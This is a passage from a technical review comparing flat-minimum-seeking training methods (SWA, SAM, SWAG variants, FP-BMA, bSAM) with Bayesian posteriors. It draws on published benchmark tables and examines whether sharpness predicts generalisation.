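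| Task and network | Ordinary | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 80.93 | +1.62 | +1.82 | +2.24 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 92.77 | −0.12 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| Trivia questions, language model | 67.74 | +0.40 | +0.89 | +0.92 |
| Molecule properties, DeeperGCN | 25.65 | +1.90 | −0.13 | +1.34 |
| Citation links, GCN | 79.52 | −0.05 | +1.32 | +1.50 |
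| Citation links, GraphSAGE | 81.95 | +1.15 | −0.31 | +0.86 |
| Protein functions, GraphSAGE | 77.79 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

SAM did best on language, where SWA was never the best method and often made no difference. SWA did better on graphs, where it improved 10 of 12 results and SAM improved fewer than half. The two citation rows use the same data with different networks, and a different method does better in each. On three tasks neither method helped. Averaging SAM's weights beat both methods on about half of the tasks, and changes across the study ranged from −0.46 to +2.60 points.

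The comparison may understate what SWA can do, because the study averaged weights from the ordinary training run without switching to the high learning rate that SWA normally uses. The averages therefore covered less of each basin.

Two of the tasks have measurements of the loss surface. The table shows the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, as the median over training batches.

| Task | Ordinary | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
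|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Summarising computer code, graph network | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

On CIFAR-100, flatter solutions were also more accurate. On the code task, SWA left the largest eigenvalue unchanged but raised the score by 0.83 points, while SAM lowered the eigenvalue a lot and gained only 0.57. A lower largest eigenvalue therefore can't account for SWA's improvement there. We can also infer little about posterior mass from the CIFAR-100 figures. If every other eigenvalue stayed the same, a fall in the largest from 673 to 237 would raise a basin's mass by a factor of only 1.7.

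The SWA solution was in the same basin as the ordinary one along the straight line between them, but a high loss barrier separated the SAM solution from the ordinary one. SAM tended to stop near a steep side of its basin. Moving a tenth of the way towards the ordinary solution gave about twice the loss of moving the same distance in the opposite direction. Averaging SAM's weights moved the solution away from the steep side, which probably explains why combining SAM with weight averaging gave the flattest solution. On the code task, the SAM solution was a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions.

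In the protein task, where neither method helped, the points with the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss on these lines were far apart. Finding a flat region of the training loss does little to improve predictions if the test loss is low somewhere else.

### Flat-seeking versions of SWAG

Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to several Bayesian methods in *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their version of SWAG, F-SWAG, fits the Gaussian after sharpness-aware training. The table compares it with ordinary SWAG.

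| Data and network | Accuracy (%), SWAG | Accuracy (%), F-SWAG | NLL, SWAG | NLL, F-SWAG | ECE, SWAG | ECE, F-SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 79.90 | 80.93 | 0.660 | 0.670 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 82.23 | 83.57 | 0.608 | 0.576 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 96.32 | 97.09 | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 79.08 | 79.17 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.028 | 0.021 |

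Accuracy rose in every row, but NLL got slightly worse in one and ECE in another. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, F-SWAG more than halved the ECE of a PreResNet-164, from 0.045 to 0.020, while accuracy barely changed. The SWAG scores match those Maddox and colleagues published in 2019, so some of the improvement may come from other differences in training.

Deep ensembles gained more from sharpness-aware training. On CIFAR-100, their NLL fell from 0.719 to 0.629 with PreResNet-164 and from 0.696 to 0.564 with the wide network. Ordinary ensembles of these networks are overconfident, and SWAG already corrects much of that, so sharpness-aware training may help ensembles partly by reducing the same overconfidence.

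Lim, Yeom and colleagues (2024), in *Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging*, asked whether approximate posteriors are flat. They drew networks from each approximation and averaged their largest Hessian eigenvalues. With an 18-layer residual network, SWAG, variational inference and a stochastic-gradient sampler all gave sharper networks than SAM did.

Their own method, FP-BMA, applies SAM's two steps to the mean and covariance of a Gaussian instead of to a single set of weights. It first moves the Gaussian in the direction that raises the loss fastest, with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new Gaussians, and then uses the gradient at the new Gaussian to update the old one. For networks trained from scratch, they used FP-BMA only in the last layer and the normalisation layers, and trained the rest with SGD.

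F-SWAG and FP-BMA consistently improved on SWAG. On CIFAR-100, the residual network's NLL was 1.594 with SWAG, 1.566 with F-SWAG and 1.342 with FP-BMA built on SWAG. For a small vision transformer, the figures were 2.008, 1.733 and 1.590.

Lim and colleagues published both eigenvalues and test scores for a pretrained residual network that they fine-tuned on ten CIFAR-10 images per class.

| Method | Largest eigenvalue | Test NLL |
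|---|---|---|
| SGD | 560 | 1.302 |
| SAM | 382 | 1.354 |
| SWAG | 602 | 1.315 |
| F-SWAG | 362 | 1.249 |
| FP-BMA with SWAG | 275 | 1.214 |

SWAG's samples were slightly sharper than the SGD solution, and the two flattest methods had the best NLL. But SAM was much flatter than SGD and had a worse NLL. The differences in NLL are also small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation for FP-BMA is 0.119).

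The high eigenvalue for SWAG is consistent with the evidence that SWA solutions are flat. SWA returns the centre of the Gaussian, but Lim and colleagues measured samples drawn around it, and in a curved basin the samples can be sharper than the centre. Samples from the exact posterior also lie away from its peak and might look sharp by the same measure.

Distance from the centre may also explain their finding that, among 30 networks drawn from one SWAG Gaussian, the sharper ones had higher error, NLL and ECE. A sample far from the centre is likely to have both higher loss and higher curvature, even if curvature has no effect on prediction.

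### A preference for flatness changes the target

These improvements do not show that the original posterior lies in flat regions, because the flat-seeking methods aim at a different distribution. Nguyen and colleagues define theirs explicitly. If $L_0$ is the average loss on the training data without weight decay, their sharpness-aware posterior, with its scale set to match an ordinary likelihood, is

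$$p_{\text{SA}}(w \mid \mathcal D) \propto p(w)\,\exp\Bigl(-n \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L_0(w+\epsilon)\Bigr).$$

The ordinary posterior has $L_0(w)$ in place of the maximum. The new form comes from an upper bound on the loss on new data, so it was chosen for prediction rather than fidelity to the original posterior.

The change can be large. For example, a network with one weight might have two separate basins, each with half of the ordinary posterior mass. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1 in one basin and 0.05 in the other, and the prior is nearly constant, the sharpness-aware posterior with $\rho = 0.1$ has 87% of its mass in the wider basin. That basin's width already contributed to its ordinary posterior mass, so the sharpness-aware posterior includes the effect of width twice.

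The effect is extreme with realistic numbers of examples. If two minima fit equally well but their largest curvatures differ by 100, their worst nearby losses differ by about 0.125 when $\rho = 0.05$. With 50,000 examples, their densities then differ by a factor of about $e^{6250}$.

An artificial test by Lim and colleagues shows the same problem. The target was an equal mixture of two round Gaussians in two dimensions, one with variance 0.5 and one with variance 1. FP-BMA settled on the wide peak, while SWAG, variational inference and the sampler settled on the narrow one. Every method missed half of the distribution, though Lim and colleagues present the result as a success for FP-BMA. All the runs started closer to the narrow peak, which may be why the other methods ended there.

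If the original posterior already lay in flat regions that predict well, and SWAG represented it accurately, favouring flatness further should improve predictions little. The observed gains therefore suggest that SWAG misses flat parts of the posterior, that a different target distribution predicts better, or both. Comparing the flat-seeking methods with HMC samples would help separate these explanations.

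### SAM as a relaxation of a Bayesian objective

Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, offer a partial reply, since they derive SAM from ordinary variational inference. Variational inference chooses a distribution $q$ that keeps both the expected training loss and the KL divergence from the prior low. If $q$ is a Gaussian with mean $m$ and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the part of the objective that depends on $m$ is

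$$\mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[\ell(m+\epsilon)\bigr] + \frac{\delta}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\delta$ sets the strength of the prior. This resembles SAM, with an average over nearby weights in place of a maximum. Möllenhoff and Khan replace the expected negative loss with its tightest convex lower bound, and the maximum then appears. They prove that for every $\rho$ there is a $\sigma$ for which SAM and the relaxed objective have the same solution, provided that SAM's uphill move has its full length $\rho$ there.

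A preference for flatness is therefore compatible with Bayesian inference, since a Gaussian of a given width that summarises a posterior should sit where the loss stays low across that width. But the proof fixes the width instead of learning it from the data, and this affects how the objective ranks basins. For a quadratic basin with Hessian $H$, SAM adds about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue to the loss, and the fixed Gaussian adds $\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}H$. The logarithm of the posterior mass instead contains $-\tfrac12\log\det H$, so the three criteria can rank the same basins differently.

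Möllenhoff and Khan also propose bSAM, which learns a separate variance for each weight. They tested it on 20-layer residual networks without data augmentation.

| Data | SGD, NLL | SAM, NLL | SWAG, NLL | bSAM, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 |

In a logistic regression with two weights, where the exact posterior can be calculated, bSAM's predictions were close to the exact ones, while SAM's were overconfident. The relaxed and original objectives also gave very similar Gaussians. These results are evidence that the relaxation is accurate in this case, but a logistic regression has only one basin, so they can't show whether the relaxation favours the right basins in a neural network.

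### Whether flatter solutions generalise better

The case for flat-seeking methods also assumes that flatness is associated with good predictions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this on several hundred networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They mainly used adaptive sharpness, which avoids the rescaling objection by scaling each weight's perturbation by the weight's size.

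They ranked networks by sharpness and by test error and computed Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A strong positive value would support the usual belief that flatter networks have lower test error.

- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
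- For 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, flatter networks did consistently worse on three sets of unusual images, such as sketches.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on test sets where their errors differed widely.

They then trained residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, where earlier work had linked sharpness to test error. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation, the two were strongly correlated. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. For the transformers, it fell as low as −0.68. The early evidence for flat minima came largely from small convolutional networks, and most of the SWAG experiments use similar ones, so the link may hold better for these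 networks than for others.

The learning rate is a likely explanation. Higher rates gave flatter solutions in these experiments. When a network trains from scratch, a high rate often improves generalisation too, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a high rate can destroy useful pretrained features, and the flatter networks then do worse on unfamiliar data. SWA also uses a high learning rate, which could cause both its flatness and its accuracy.

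Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a simple model in which they could calculate sharpness exactly. The average loss near a solution was a good guide to generalisation when the true solution had few nonzero weights, but the worst loss nearby was more suitable when the weights were evenly sized, so no single measure can be right for every data set.

Later work partly confirms their result. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that ordinary sharpness is an unreliable guide to generalisation for the language model GPT-2. With the optimiser AdamW, sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the generalisation gap, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

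Other researchers think the measures are at fault. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian, which is also unaffected by rescaling, and finds that it correlates strongly with generalisation. Training that penalises this measure also outperformed existing versions of SAM. However, this entropy describes how evenly curvature is spread over directions, not the basin's volume, so its success would not show that basins with more posterior mass predict better.

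*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the size of the weights, because rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. This is closer to the Bayesian calculation, in which the prior penalises large weights. The negative results for transformers may also depend on symmetries that adaptive sharpness does not remove. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers have symmetries beyond rescaling, and that a meaningful measure must treat all equivalent weight settings as one point.
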